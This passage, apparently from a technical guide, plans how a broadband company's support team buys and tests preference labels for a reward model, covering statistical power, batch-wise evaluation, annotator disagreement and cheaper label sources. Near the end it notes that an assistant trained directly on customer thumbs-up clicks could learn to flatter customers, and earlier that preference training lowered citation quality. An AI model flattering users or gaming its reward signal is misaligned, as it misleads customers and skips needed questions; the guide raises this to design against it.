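After removing near-duplicates, the team takes 2,000 held-out prompts from the latest month of customer messages and its training prompts from earlier months. Zhao and colleagues also split their data by time, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. The team uses the 400 comparisons with a second label to estimate how often the two labels agree, to within about 4 percentage points. If agreement has fallen below about 67%, the annotators are probably less consistent than they were in the pilot, and the team should pause.

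If two reward models disagree on 20% of the comparisons, the smallest gap the set can reliably detect is

2.80 × √(0.20 / 2,000) = 2.8 percentage points

or about 3 points. At the summarisation project's rate of 1.1 points per doubling, the team has the following chances of detecting an improvement.

| Sizes compared | True gain | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 8,000 | 1.1 points | 20% |
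| 2,000 and 8,000 | 2.2 points | 59% |
| 1,000 and 8,000 | 3.3 points | 91% |

The team therefore compares each new reward model with one trained on a random eighth of the same data, which is three doublings smaller. If it stopped buying labels whenever a single doubling brought no significant gain, it would usually stop too early. The comparison needs no extra labels. A measured gain of at least 2 points is significant, and the team treats it as a reason to buy more.

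Even this test can miss real progress. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy on the unanimous pairs from 66.8% to about 71%. But its accuracy against one randomly chosen label per pair started at 59.0% and ended between 58.9% and 60.2%. If half the pairs were unanimous and training changed nothing on the rest, a 4-point gain on the unanimous pairs would be only 2 points overall, which the support team's set would detect only about half the time. The team should therefore investigate a flat result before deciding that more data is useless.

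### Planning the training data

The team chooses half of the training prompts to match the real mix of customer messages and divides the other half equally among six types of request. If account security makes up 1% of messages, this plan gives it about 1,400 of the 15,800 comparisons, compared with 158 from sampling real traffic alone. No single product or fault may supply more than 3% of the prompts, a limit that Nie and colleagues applied to individual chatbot characters.

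The replies come from different sources as the project advances. In this table, each comparison counts under its most recent source. "Best of 16" means the reply that the current reward model scored highest out of 16 replies from the starting assistant.

| Training total | New comparisons | Starting assistant | Other models and human agents | Best of 16 | Latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
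| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 600 | 600 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 15,800 | 7,800 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The team removes identical and trivially easy pairs, then samples at random from the rest. About a third of the comparisons pair replies from different sources, to vary the difficulty. The team doesn't try a more elaborate selection rule, because it could confirm the rule's advantage on the held-out set only if that advantage were at least about 3 points.

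Annotators also skip prompts they are not qualified to judge. Wang and colleagues removed programming questions from HelpSteer2 for this reason. The support team sends prompts about complicated network faults to its engineers, who label them using the same instructions.

### Four purchases

Before each purchase, the team writes down what it expects to do next and which result would change its mind.

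| Training total | Planned decision | Result that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Buy 2,000 more, half of them best-of-16 comparisons | Held-out accuracy below 53%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing: look for a fault in the data or training code |
| 4,000 | Train a first policy and buy 4,000 more, half of them involving its replies | One type of request near 50% while the others do well: check agreement on that type, then move the next purchase towards it |
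| 8,000 | Train a new policy and buy the remaining 7,800 | A gain of less than 2 points over the random eighth, with similar accuracy on old and new replies: stop buying this mix |
| 15,800 | Stop and compare policies | A clear gain over the random eighth and a policy that people prefer: consider a larger budget |

The team holds back 5% of the prompts in each purchase and uses them to choose settings and checkpoints. It trains three models at each size and averages their results on the main held-out set.

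| Training comparisons | Held-out accuracy | Gain from the last doubling | Accuracy with a random eighth of the data | Gain over the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 63.4% | | | |
| 4,000 | 65.0% | 1.6 points | 60.4% | 4.6 points |
| 8,000 | 66.5% | 1.5 | 62.1% | 4.4 |
| 15,800 | 67.7% | 1.2 | 63.6% | 4.1 |

No gain from a single doubling is statistically significant, since each has a margin of error of about ±2 points. Each gain over three doublings is well outside that margin, so the team keeps buying labels.

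The held-out set contains few replies like the latest policy's, so the team also tests the existing reward model on each new batch of labels before training on it. Suppose the model trained on 4,000 comparisons correctly predicts 57% of the 2,000 labels for comparisons that involve the first policy's replies. The margin of error is about ±2 points, so the model is clearly weaker on these comparisons than on the held-out set, where it scored 65%. The team would then keep buying comparisons of the policy's replies even if accuracy on the held-out set had stopped rising.

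The two measurements diverged widely in Meta's chatbot project. On comparisons from existing conversations, Nie and colleagues' reward models scored between 55% and 62% on batches collected after their training data. Once a batch was included in training, accuracy on it was between 72% and 74%, though part of the increase may reflect similarities among comparisons in the same batch. Accuracy on the oldest batch rose only from 72.5% to 74.2% as three newer batches were added to the training data, so a team that tested only on an old test set would have seen little of the benefit.

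Larger projects can set aside a new test set from every batch. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its earlier chat models, describes collecting comparisons in weekly batches and holding out 1,000 from each. Holding out that many would use up half of the support team's first training purchase. Meta also collected fresh comparisons from the latest model before each round of policy training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds, with harder prompts as the model improved and a reward model trained on all the preference data available so far. Both accounts support the plan's general approach, although neither project tested it against buying the same number of labels all at once.

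Preferences can also reward the wrong quality in customer support. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on their agents' stronger preferences, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the replies that agents had adopted, both scores rose above the starting model's, to 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for citation. The support team therefore has annotators mark whether they would actually send the reply they prefer, and checks the policy's facts separately.

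The budget includes no labels for comparing finished policies. If the team stops at 8,000 labels, it can use about 780 of the rest to look for a 55% preference for one policy over another. If it uses all 20,000 on the reward model, the managers will have to make those comparisons themselves.

The stopping rule also has to fit the contract. Lambert notes that vendors plan deliveries weeks ahead, so the company should negotiate the right to stop or change the mix at 4,000 and 8,000 comparisons. Otherwise, it may have to accept the last 7,800 regardless of the results.

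### If people want different things

Now suppose the second pilot reaches only 60% agreement, even though the instructions are clear. The team spends 300 labels asking annotators to repeat some of their earlier choices, and they choose the same reply 80% of the time. They are fairly consistent with themselves but not with each other. Their comments show that about half want the shortest reply that fixes the problem, while the others want a full explanation.

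Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu et al.) reports that some preferences remain ill-defined or personal even under careful labelling, and questions whether one reward model can capture them all. If the company bought the remaining labels, it would still not know which style to use. It has three options.

The simplest option is for the company to choose the style of reply itself. If it wants short replies, it can say so in the labeling instructions and run another pilot. The reward model will then reflect the company's choice, and customers who want more detail will have to ask for it.

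Alternatively, the team can attach a written criterion to each comparison, such as "the customer wants a quick fix". *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, used such criteria and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. The researchers removed 23% of their samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators could not agree. A similar loss would cut the support team's remaining 15,500 training comparisons to about 9,600.

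The third option is to train a separate reward model for each group. Suppose annotators who want the same style agree 75% of the time. Each model would learn from 7,750 labels, worth about 3,900 consistent ones by the multiplier. A shared model would learn from all 15,500, but at 60% agreement they are worth only 3,100. If the team also split the held-out set, the smallest gap it could reliably detect for each group would rise to about 4 points.

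Separate models help only if the assistant can tell which style a customer wants, for example from an account setting. Meta had an easier distinction to make when it trained one Llama 2 reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The safety model scored 1.7 points higher than the helpfulness model on safety comparisons and 7 points lower on helpfulness comparisons.

### If labels are almost free

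The company's own support agents could instead choose between two draft replies as part of their normal work. At Airbnb, each agent labelled about 11 cases a day and served customers about as productively as colleagues who did no labelling. At that rate, forty agents would produce 20,000 labels in about nine weeks, so waiting two weeks for pilots would lose about 4,400 labels.

If disagreement is random, about 33,000 labels at 61% agreement are as useful as 15,800 at 73%. At $2 a label, the extra 17,200 would cost $34,400, and fixing the instructions first would clearly be better. If each label instead takes five cents of an agent's time, the extra labels would cost $860, which could easily be less than the cost of the managers' time for two pilots. If so, the company should start collecting labels and run its checks at the same time.

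In the first week, the managers should still label about 100 of the same comparisons as the annotators and look for errors the annotators share, because more labels would not have corrected annotators who rewarded forbidden refunds. The team should also set aside the held-out prompts before any training, and store the version of the instructions with every label so that it can later drop a faulty batch.

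Customers' reactions are even cheaper, but they are a less reliable substitute for comparisons. Nie and colleagues found that users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving one to a clarifying question. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying goodnight. A support assistant trained directly on such clicks could learn to flatter customers instead of asking necessary questions, such as which router they own. Nie and colleagues used these signals to help select training examples, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

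A team can also start with existing data while it collects its own. Meta used public comparisons to start the Llama 2 reward models while annotators were still working. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends machine-labelled or public data for the early stages, and slower, more careful collection for later stages and specialised fields. The broadband company could train a first reward model this way during its pilots. Public data will not contain the company's refund rules, so the company would still need the pilots before asking people to label refund cases.
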